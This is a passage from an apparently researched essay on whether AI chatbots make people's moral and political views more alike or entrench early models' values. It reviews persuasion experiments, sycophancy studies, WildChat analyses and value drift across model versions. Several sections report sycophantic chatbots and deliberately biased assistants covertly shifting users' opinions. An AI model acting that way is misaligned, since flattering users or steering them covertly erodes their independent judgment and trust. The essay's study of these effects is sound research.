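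Neither the fall in Wikipedia reading nor Luettgau and colleagues' 13% estimate for chatbot use among UK voters shows how often people who get an AI answer open its sources. This question is more pressing because search engines increasingly show an AI answer first. Wright and colleagues are alarmed that web search is moving towards designs that offer only AI answers.

AI summaries could make a rare view much less familiar or much more so, depending on how many people read no further and what the summaries contain. Suppose everyone curious about the doctor question used to read ten randomly chosen texts, so that about 10% of them came across the 1% view. If nine in ten now stop at a summary that leaves it out, and the rest read as before, only about 1% come across it. If the summary mentions all three views, everyone does.

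People may also learn less from an AI answer than from working something out. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. Readers may therefore remember less about a view from an AI summary than from a book, even if the summary is accurate.

### Moral views without an agreed truth

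Both models measure beliefs against a truth. Many people doubt that moral questions have true answers, and those who think they do disagree about what the answers are. The doctor question has no "true distribution" of 90%, 9% and 1%, even if those are the shares of texts that give each answer.

We could measure distance from the range of views that people hold or once held, instead of from the truth. This fits Peterson's broad use of "knowledge", and the distance would measure how well public discussion represents that range. But a greater distance would no longer mean that the public was more mistaken. If people heard all three arguments about the doctor and then agreed on one, the distance would rise just as it would if they had forgotten the other two.

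The change also weakens the incentive that protects rare knowledge in Peterson's model. A researcher who finds a forgotten recipe for concrete can show that it works and profit from it, but someone who revives a forgotten moral position has no comparable test and may meet disapproval. One careful reader in a hundred can correct a summary's factual errors for the rest, but can restore a moral view only if other people find it convincing.

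A view may also survive only in its opponents' words. Peterson mentions Basilides, an early Christian thinker whom we know only through texts that denounced and sometimes misrepresented him. An AI summary could do something similar, though milder, by giving a minority position one sentence and leaving out the reasons its supporters find persuasive.

Other features of moral life make the models look too pessimistic. People usually learn their moral views from parents, religious communities, friends and arguments, not by comparing how easy different sources are to use. They often learn these views before they are old enough to use a chatbot, and many keep them out of loyalty or faith. An easier summary therefore competes less directly with these influences than with a library book.

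In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the economic model because its generations don't overlap. Each group of people makes its decisions and is replaced by an identical group, so no grandmother can teach a child what the public has stopped discussing. Peterson's generations likewise get their picture of the world from public knowledge. Adding families would slow the loss considerably. If parents passed a view held by 1% of people on to 90% of their children, and nobody else adopted it, about 0.35% of people would still hold it after ten generations, or about 250 years.

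This protection is uneven. A church can teach its members' children a position that no chatbot mentions. But the conditional answer to the doctor question isn't tied to any particular community, and people are more likely to reach it by reading or by arguing about a hard case. Views like this may depend most on the public sources that AI answers could displace.

The externality in the economic model may also apply to public argument. On the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues studied, anyone can read the reasons people give for their verdicts. Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get better advice, but nobody else can see the exchange or disagree with it. If many people did the same, the public would lose a record of how others reason about hard cases. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow shows that this can happen with programming questions, but not that it has happened with moral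 ones.

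## Do people's own views become more alike when they use AI?

AI assistants can change people's opinions, including moral ones, but people who change their minds don't necessarily end up closer to one another. Most experiments measure how far people's views move on average, and few measure whether those views become more alike. One experiment that came close to measuring this found that a chatbot made people's choices more similar, even though it tended to take each user's side. Evidence from everyday use is mixed and hard to interpret.

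### Persuasion and convergence

When an AI text persuades many readers, it can also homogenise their views, meaning that it brings them closer together. Suppose each person's view on a moral question is a number, *x*, and the text takes the position *t*. A reader who moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the text ends up at (1 − *w*)*x* + *wt*. If everyone reads the same text and moves by the same fraction, the term *wt* is the same for everybody and affects only the average. The factor 1 − *w* multiplies the difference between any two people's views, so the variance falls to (1 − *w*)² of its original value, or 81% when *w* = 0.1.

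A balanced overview would narrow opinion as much as a partisan text if people moved the same fraction of the way towards it. Ten such moves would leave about 12% of the variance if nothing else influenced people in between. Peterson's model of AI summaries likewise assumes that everyone who uses AI draws on the same truncated source.

Chatbots can give different people different answers. Suppose equal numbers of people start with views at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and anyone who changes their view moves a tenth of the way towards what they read.

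| What people read | Views afterwards | Variance compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| The same text, at 8 | 2.6, 5.3, 8 | 81% |
| A text that matches their own view | 2, 5, 8 | 100% |
| A more extreme version of their own view (at 0, 5 or 10) | 1.8, 5, 8.2 | 114% |
| A text from the other side (at 8, 5 or 2) | 2.6, 5, 7.4 | 64% |
| The same text, at 8, but only people in the middle move | 2, 5.3, 8 | 100% |

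In the last case, the text persuades a third of its readers and raises the average, but the spread of their views stays almost unchanged. So if a study reports only the average shift, we can't tell whether people became more alike.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for social media with one group and against it with the other. These participants could accept suggestions word by word, but they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any.

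The assistants shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted attitudes by 0.19 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The writers' attitudes therefore moved less than half as far as the opinions in their posts. A model later trained on such posts would learn a larger shift in opinion than the writers had undergone.

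The survey took place in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the new attitudes lasted. It also wasn't designed to test homogenisation, because the two assistants pulled people in opposite directions. If the spread within each group stayed the same, the two assisted groups combined would have about 4% more variance than the unaided writers.

Several of the same researchers have since run two similar experiments, published in *Science Advances* and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and every assisted writer saw suggestions in favour of it. On a five-point scale, the assisted writers' attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of unaided writers. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none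 of the suggested words shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

This is closer to a test of what happens when everyone gets the same text, but the result is still an average, which can't show whether attitudes became more alike. Suppose attitudes started at an average of 3 and the assistant's position was 5. If everyone moved a quarter of the way towards it, the average would rise by half a point and the variance would fall to 56% of its original value. If everyone moved up by half a point instead, the average would rise by the same amount but the variance wouldn't change.

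In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, but not in the control group. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't reduce the effect. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

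These studies used assistants that were deliberately given a strong bias, so they show what a biased assistant could do rather than what ordinary ones are doing. Researchers could use similar experiments to test for homogenisation by comparing the spread of attitudes in each group. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a comparison of two groups of 500 people would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a fall in variance to 81% of the other group's level.

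### Moral advice and conversation

People also follow explicit moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it gave reasons. The paper concludes that people follow the advice because of the dilemma itself, not because the chatbot argues well.

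The paper also cites earlier work by Krügel and colleagues in which ChatGPT's advice was arbitrary, favouring each option about equally often. Advice like this can make a population's views more varied. Suppose 10% of users hold a minority answer to the doctor question, and one user in five adopts whatever the chatbot recommends. If it always recommends the majority answer, "never", the minority share falls to 8%. If it recommends a minority answer half the time, the share rises to 18%, even though users are just as easily influenced.

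*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that provides the best evidence on whether moral changes last. Fifty-three people recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Two weeks later, 47 people rated the scenarios again. The table gives the average ratings for the 26 people whom the first chatbot pushed in both directions.

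| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| None (control) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Some of the change could be regression to the mean. Very high or low ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to be less extreme the second time, even without any attempt at persuasion. The control ratings started near the middle on average, so they would barely show this effect. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out, but control scenarios with equally high or low starting ratings would have been a better comparison.

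Teng and colleagues also say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly. At the follow-up, the overall difference between the persuasive and control conversations was only just significant (p = 0.043). The experiment is moderate evidence that a moral shift can last two weeks.

The researchers told the chatbot to pull every rating towards 5, so the convergence was built into the design and isn't evidence that people converge spontaneously. It was also people's ratings of different acts that moved closer together, not different people's ratings of the same act.

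In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Their attitudes shifted significantly overall. In the conversations, people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If only moderates change their views, the spread of views may stay the same or grow.

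People can also agree more with an AI while their beliefs become more extreme. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), agreement with the AI's stance rose by 15.2 percentage points on matters of opinion and by 16.7 points in a fact-checking task. The fact-checking answers also clustered more at the two ends of the scale.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and tend to support what users already think. We might expect this to keep people's views apart, since each person would hear mostly arguments for their own side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a chatbot in their experiment, and 82% expected it to push people's views further apart.

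Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest, how much money to give to another person, and whether to support a public policy. Each person faced ten of these decisions. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot before choosing or chose straight away. The researchers compared the average choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions.

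The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between the two camps was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among people who had used it, and the effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but it didn't leave the camps significantly further apart than using no chatbot.

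Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. People who used it were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a right answer. They call the smaller gap between people depolarisation and consider it reassuring, but it is also some of the best experimental evidence that AI makes people more alike. Convergence is an improvement when a question has a right answer, but there is no such standard for how much to give to a stranger. A smaller gap there could mean that people had considered both sides or that they had given up some of their differences.

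If the two camps were equal in size, started one standard deviation apart, and kept the same spread within each camp, reducing the gap between them by 0.22 would cut the total variance by roughly 10%. Comparing two averages can't show whether unusual choices within a camp disappeared. People also chose straight after the conversation, so the effect might have faded later.

The result may not extend to entrenched political disputes. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues. Chatbots told to agree or disagree with users sometimes did shift attitudes.

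A chatbot that disagrees with every user could narrow the spread of users' opinions more than one that gives everyone the same text. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed the user's opinion shifted opinions more than the two other kinds tested. The paper recommends such chatbots as preparation for open-minded discussion with other people. If they moved people on both sides towards the middle, they would make people more open-minded but also make their views more alike.

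Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people interact with assistants that expressed various opinions. People preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more persuasive. If users could choose assistants by their opinions, people on each side of an issue might mainly hear their own side's arguments.

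However, people seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less and found it less useful, but *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which users preferred overly agreeable models. The two results are compatible if people like some agreement but find too much of it unhelpful.

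Ghosh and colleagues argue that current chatbots reinforce what users already believe and also push everyone towards the same average views. These effects work against each other, because a chatbot that agreed with everybody would leave the differences between people intact. Evidence of sycophancy therefore doesn't show that people's views are becoming more alike.

Most of these experiments measure how an AI affects people one at a time, but people also influence one another. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulates groups of people who use language models. Neutral models had the least influence on group opinion, and models personalised to each user's profile had the most. Neutral models had more influence in like-minded groups, perhaps because they introduced a perspective that the group lacked.

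AI can also affect whom people talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested messages to people who could switch between discussion groups. How often a person used the suggestions was not significantly linked to changes in the range of opinions around them. According to the paper, this suggests that AI affects the network as a whole, so an experiment on isolated users could miss its influence.

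### Similar writing and similar values

There is much more evidence that AI makes people's writing alike than that it makes their views alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies of language, perspectives and reasoning. In a study it describes by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants used AI suggestions to write about topics such as food, and their essays became more like those of American participants and lost references to local rituals and symbols. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were less varied in meaning. The review also reports that writing style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers.

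Outside the laboratory, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that petitions became 23% more similar to one another in countries where a petition website introduced an AI writing tool. The researchers estimated this by comparing countries with and without the tool over time. Like one of Guo and colleagues' measures, theirs compares numerical representations of meaning, so it picks up similarity in subject and wording as well as opinion. A petition to close a street to cars and one to keep it open could become more alike in structure and tone even if the petitioners still disagreed just as much.

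The Indian essays are more worrying because they lost cultural content. But someone who leaves a ritual out of an essay may still practise it and care about it. Sourati and colleagues argue that people who write with AI for long enough may come to think differently too. Jakesch's results make this plausible, but Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack long-term studies of how AI use affects thinking.

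### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues used a formal model and simulations, and also looked for signs of homogenisation in WildChat. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT, collected over a year through a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated uses, such as other companies' software.

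They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and studied those that came from users' messages. They then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, grouping specific concepts under broader subjects. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. For each pair, they find the smallest branch that contains both and divide the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch. If *A* is the average of this ratio over all pairs and *N* is the number of concepts in the tree, then

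lineage diversity = 1 − log *A* / log *N*.

In a tree of a million concepts, a set of conversations scores 1 if no two of its concepts share a branch smaller than the whole tree. It scores 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair contains 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. A pair of identical concepts has a ratio of a million, so if one pair in a thousand were identical and the rest unrelated, the score would still be about 0.5. A fall in lineage diversity could therefore mean that a few popular topics had become slightly more popular, while nearly every rare topic remained.

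Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over the year. For value-laden concepts, it fell significantly in conversations with GPT-4 but rose significantly in those with GPT-3.5. They suggest that people may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains such a large difference in moral and political topics.

They then tested what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most influences on what people talk about change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. The data covered two switches for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4, and on the main measure the trend turned significantly downwards after all three. Other measures and ways of selecting the data mostly gave similar results, but after the second GPT-3.5 switch only two of the six analyses showed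 a significant decline, and one pointed upwards.

These results could still reflect a change in who was using the website. Qiu and colleagues checked this by following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for each person's identity, language and other characteristics. More version switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was significant on only two (p = 0.03 and 0.04). The researchers regard both measures as secondary because neither accounts for how closely topics are related. On the main measure, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Because the six measures use overlapping data, their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

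### From topics to beliefs

The WildChat analysis measures what people raise in conversation, not what they believe. Someone might mention euthanasia because they are writing an essay, have a dying parent, or want help translating a news article. Three people who each gave a different answer to the doctor question would probably all produce concepts such as "lying" and "patient rights". If they all came to agree on "never", the measure might not change. It could also fall without anyone changing their mind, for example if many users asked about the same election.

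A change in the trend after a switch also doesn't show that people and models had been influencing each other. A new version might write better code, refuse more requests or know about more recent events, and people might use it differently for any of those reasons. Under the lock-in hypothesis, diversity falls because the new version learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. The test can't tell whether that happened or whether the fall came from an ordinary change in the product. With only three switches, other events at around the same time could also have affected the results.

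The website's users may also differ from other people, and those who find a chatbot unhelpful tend to stop using it. Qiu and colleagues found that with greater use, diversity tended to fall among the heaviest users but rise among lighter users. They think these departures, along with new users gradually finding more uses for ChatGPT, probably explain the rise.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the declines occurred. They recommend randomised trials. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes the answers people see. Such a trial could give everyone in one group the same answers to moral questions, give another group a wider range of answers, and compare how much people's privately stated views vary within each group months later.

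## Would the values of early models become permanent?

A feedback loop could drastically narrow the range of views that models and people express without preserving any of the views of the first widely used models. This differs from entrenchment, in which the first models' values survive because those models came first. People who talk about lock-in usually fear entrenchment.

### Where each process would end

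The processes that narrow a model's output end in different places, and the first model's values affect only some of the outcomes.

| Process | End state | Influence of the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance loss | One of the starting answers, at random | Its shares set the odds |
| Low-temperature sampling | The most common starting answer | It determines which answer is ahead |
| Selection by fixed preferences | The answer that selectors like best | None, if it gave that answer at least occasionally |
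| Iterated learning | The learner's prior expectations | None |
| Mutual averaging | A compromise between people and the model | A fixed weight in the compromise |

On the doctor question, losing answers by chance would usually leave only "never". But if raters consistently preferred "only if asked in advance", repeated training would leave only that answer, even though the first model hardly ever gave it. The range of answers would then have narrowed to one without preserving the first model's values.

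In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied this mathematically, with languages in mind. Their learners are Bayesian, so they start with prior expectations and adjust them to what they hear. If each learner then picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it now seems, the first speaker's influence gradually fades. In the long run, how often each hypothesis appears matches its probability under the learners' shared prior.

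Suppose a learner's prior counts as much as ten answers to the doctor question, three of them minority answers, and the learner receives 90 answers from its predecessor. On average, the share of minority answers then moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward 30% in each generation. After ten generations, the average share rises to 23% if the first speaker gives minority answers 10% of the time, and falls to 51% if the first speaker gives them 90% of the time. After 50 generations, the average share is about 30% in both cases.

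A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is what it would write before learning from its predecessor. In the senators' experiment by Kovač and colleagues, this prior depended on the base model, and strongly partisan chains became more moderate, as iterated learning predicts. However, if early models wrote much of the text in later pre-training sets, their values could persist by becoming part of the prior. A direct test would start several chains from models with different values, treat the chains identically, and check whether the differences last.

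### A simple model of mutual influence

The earlier calculation of how far a minority view would shrink kept people's own views fixed. To let people and models influence each other, we can adapt a 1974 idea from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who described how a group reaches consensus when its members repeatedly average one another's opinions. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

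Let *h* be the share of people who hold a minority answer to the doctor question, and let *m* be the share of a model's answers that express one. During each generation, people move a fraction *c* of the way towards the model. The next model learns from a mix in which *a* is the human share. So

new *h* = (1 − *c*)*h* + *cm*

new *m* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

People's share changes by *c* times the gap between the two, and the model's share changes by *a* times the gap in the other direction. The sum *ah* + *cm* therefore stays the same in every generation. If the starting shares are *h*₀ and *m*₀, the two shares meet at

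(*ah*₀ + *cm*₀) / (*a* + *c*),

and the early model keeps a weight of *c*/(*a* + *c*) permanently. The table starts with 10% of people and 2% of the first model's answers.

| Human share of training text | How far people move each generation | Weight of the first model | Where both shares end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 83% | 3.3% |

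This is entrenchment in the strict sense, because a different first model would have led to a different result. But the first model's lasting effect is small if people are hard to influence and developers use plenty of human text. In the first row, the minority view loses less than one percentage point among people and recovers from 2% to 9.3% in the model.

If each model also reproduces the minority answers at only 0.8 of their share in its training text, both shares decay to zero. With half human text, they halve about every 44 generations if people move 5% of the way each time, and about every seven if people move 50%. At one generation a year, the slower halving would take more than four decades. The shares reach zero whatever the first model's answers were, even if 40% of them were minority answers. A consistent bias therefore eliminates the minority view and erases the first model's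 influence.

People who form their views independently of AI change both results. In this example, 5% of the population does so in each generation, and one in ten of them reaches a minority answer. Another 5% change their views to match the model's mix of answers. If the model reproduces views faithfully, the minority share returns to 10% among people and in the model's answers, whatever the first model's values were. The remaining gap halves about every 15 generations. If the model has the 0.8 bias, the minority share stops falling at 7.5% among people and 5% in the model's answers.

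Even a small independent group prevents complete loss, though it works slowly. If only 1% of people in each generation form their own views, the biased loop settles at 3.8% among people and 2.5% in the model. In the faithful loop, the first model's influence takes about 76 generations to halve, so it might look permanent to anyone alive at the time.

Nobody has measured *c*. The persuasion experiments record how far people's opinions shift over minutes or weeks, usually on one question, and people hear from many other sources before the next model comes out.

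### How a loop could create false certainty

In the averaging model, people's views move but nobody becomes more certain. Qiu and colleagues built a formal model in which growing certainty produces lock-in. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, and each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. Each agent, human or AI, averages its own measurements to form a private estimate. Its aggregate belief combines that estimate with what it hears from others, giving more weight to sources that are more certain and that it trusts more.

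The AI hears from everybody and trusts each person to a degree λ₁ (lambda). People hear only from the AI, which they trust to a degree λ₂. A trust of 1 means counting a source's stated certainty in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

The problem is double counting. Someone tells the AI what they think, and the AI combines this with everyone else's reports and passes the result back. The person treats the result as independent confirmation, although it partly consists of their own opinion. They then report their opinion again with more confidence, and the cycle repeats.

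Each full cycle multiplies the recycled certainty by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, because the AI adds up reports from *N* − 1 people, discounted by λ₁, and each person takes in the total, discounted by λ₂. The recycled certainty fades if this product is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Evidence from people's own measurements grows only in proportion to time, so when the product is above 1, new measurements eventually hardly matter.

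According to the theorem, the agents' aggregate beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is larger. The printed statement refers to the agents' private estimates, but the proof is about their aggregate beliefs. The private estimates approach the truth in either case, because each averages more and more independent measurements. Numerical runs agreed with the result for aggregate beliefs. At a product of 0.9, beliefs converged to the truth, and at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value. At exactly 1, beliefs still moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

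With 100 people and one AI, trust slightly above 0.1 on each side is enough to cross the threshold. But trust may fall as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

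The theorem also shows only that the locked-in belief would not be exactly right, not how wrong it would be. In the model's equations, a measurement counts (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ times as much as one made two rounds later. If this product is 1.1, the final belief depends mainly on measurements from the first few dozen rounds, and with 100 people, the errors in those measurements would largely cancel. With equal trust on both sides, the group's final belief would typically be off by about 2% of the usual error in a single measurement.

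The danger is greater if everyone's early evidence is wrong in the same direction, for example because they all read the same few sources. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that errors are independent. It also gives the AI no distinctive values at the start, so the early opinion that gets locked in is that of the whole group, including the AI.

Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where trust varies between people and over time, provided that it changes slowly and the combined trust stays above the threshold. If the combined trust later fell below the threshold permanently, the lock-in would end, because the recycled certainty would fade and people's own evidence would count again.

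### A simulated public

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 members of the public and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

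In each round, the authority received an agent's belief and beliefs from the group, and picked the one it judged best. The agent then stated an updated belief in fewer than ten words, following an instruction about how much to trust the authority. GPT-4.1 scored each belief from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg simulation, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

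Agents were told not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which discouraged moderate positions and probably explains some of the extremism. Kovač and colleagues gave no such instruction when they retrained models on tweets, and the share of politically neutral text grew. Some of the simulated agents still moderated their claims. One went from blaming Trump's lies for the decline of public discourse to blaming society, politics and the media in general. How often this happened depended on the language model.

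The agents may have converged because the authority kept returning their own opinions to them. But the same model played every role, so any leaning it had could also have drawn all the agents to the same position, as in iterated learning. Repeating the simulation with an authority that never saw the group's beliefs would help distinguish these explanations.

The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, though Qiu and colleagues would like to add such evidence in future work. Since no model was retrained or replaced, the simulation can't show whether one model's values survive in the next.

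### What developers and rivals can change

Developers replace real models and can change a new model's values in post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports experiments that used preference training to push models towards supportive or opposing stances on various topics. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, training towards opposition raised the probability of an opposing answer on abortion by 0.68, and training towards support raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.41.

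The effect varied a lot by topic and method. On climate change, the same method shifted answers by only 0.11 and 0.19. Another method, SimPO, moved the abortion answers by 0.07 towards opposition and 0.14 towards support. So a developer can overturn an inherited leaning on one topic and barely change the leaning on another.

Developers also revise their published specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. New human text further reduces the chance that early models' values will persist, because it records arguments and experiences those models could not have learned about, such as a court case that leads people to reconsider what doctors owe their patients.

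Competition between models helps only if their values differ. *PoliticsBench* (2026) rated eight models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between +19 and +39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and also found consistent centre-left and progressive tendencies.

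When chatbots share a leaning, it can persist more easily because people who switch chatbots will mostly encounter it again. The leaning didn't necessarily come from the first models, because developers train their models on much of the same human text and may hire raters with similar views.

### Changes from one version to the next

If early models' values were already entrenched, successive versions should have similar values. *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?* (Walker and Timoneda, 2025) compared two of OpenAI's models by having each complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. Human coders counted the completions that supported abortion rights.

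| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 129 | 448 |
| Swedish | 147 | 213 |
| Polish | 109 | 161 |

In English, the share of these completions rose from 26% to 90% from one model to the next. The other 74% of the earlier model's completions were not all opposed to abortion, since some were neutral, such as a remark about visits to the doctor. Still, GPT-3.5's pattern of answers on this question clearly did not last.

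The difference between Swedish and Polish did last, and grew slightly. Walker and Timoneda attribute it to the training text, since Swedish society is more liberal about abortion than Polish society. If they are right, both models learned the difference from people, so it lasted without being entrenched by an early model.

The paper attributes the shift between versions to OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 less likely to take sides or use offensive language. This is plausible, particularly because the change was largest in English, where OpenAI had concentrated those efforts. But GPT-4 was also larger and had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

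The direction of the change depended on the task. When Walker and Timoneda had the models classify 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, GPT-4 labelled fewer tweets left-leaning than GPT-3.5 did, in both Swedish and Polish. For tweets about the economy, the estimated probability of a left-leaning label fell from 80% to 69% in Swedish and from 59% to 41% in Polish. A single sentence about abortion therefore doesn't reliably show how a model's politics changed overall.

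Euronews (2025) describes a Peking University study that gave several models the same political test more than 3,000 times each. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time but stayed in the test's "libertarian left" region.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using about 4,000 answers. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still had progressive personality profiles. Part of the early profile thus survived several model replacements, but the comparison can't establish why.

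Meta's models moved the other way. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models 38 statements from a German voting-advice tool and placed each model on a left–right scale based on where parties sit in parliament. Two Llama 3 models were on average 3 percentage points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size. Size made a larger difference. The smallest models were about 9% left of centre and the largest about 22%, so a developer could shift a model's apparent politics just by making it bigger.

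Moral judgments have not changed steadily across versions either. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compared models' choices with people's in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Across three versions of Google's small Gemma model, the distance from human judgments rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0. Google's Gemini models stayed near 0.9 for several versions before rising to 1.1. Later models did not simply repeat the first version's judgments, but their judgments did not move closer to people's.

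These studies mainly measure averages, which can shift without the range of values changing. A model whose abortion completions changed from mostly neutral to mostly supportive may be just as narrow as before.

### Changes that users don't see

Values can also change while a chatbot keeps the same name. *Changing Tunes* tracked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for 36 weeks, using 200 questions about real regulatory changes. The answers were mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also became more hedged, so the models may have been getting vaguer as well as changing position.

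Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. For four of the five, scores given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Scores from different chatbots on the same day usually differed more, by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

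Mistral's chatbot was the exception, as its scores shifted by about a full point after its service changed in the middle of the month. Vasilyev found two other service changes that altered judgments, one in Claude Sonnet 5 and one in Claude Opus 5. Users saw little or no sign of any of the three changes.

All five chatbot configurations still ranked the four administrations in the same order, and two configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons. A month is too short to test for permanence, but these results show that small day-to-day variation can coexist with sudden changes by the provider.

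*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger reversal, found by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had flipped by the second test. This was a change in conduct rather than in moral opinion, but it shows that treating a product's name as evidence of continuity is risky.

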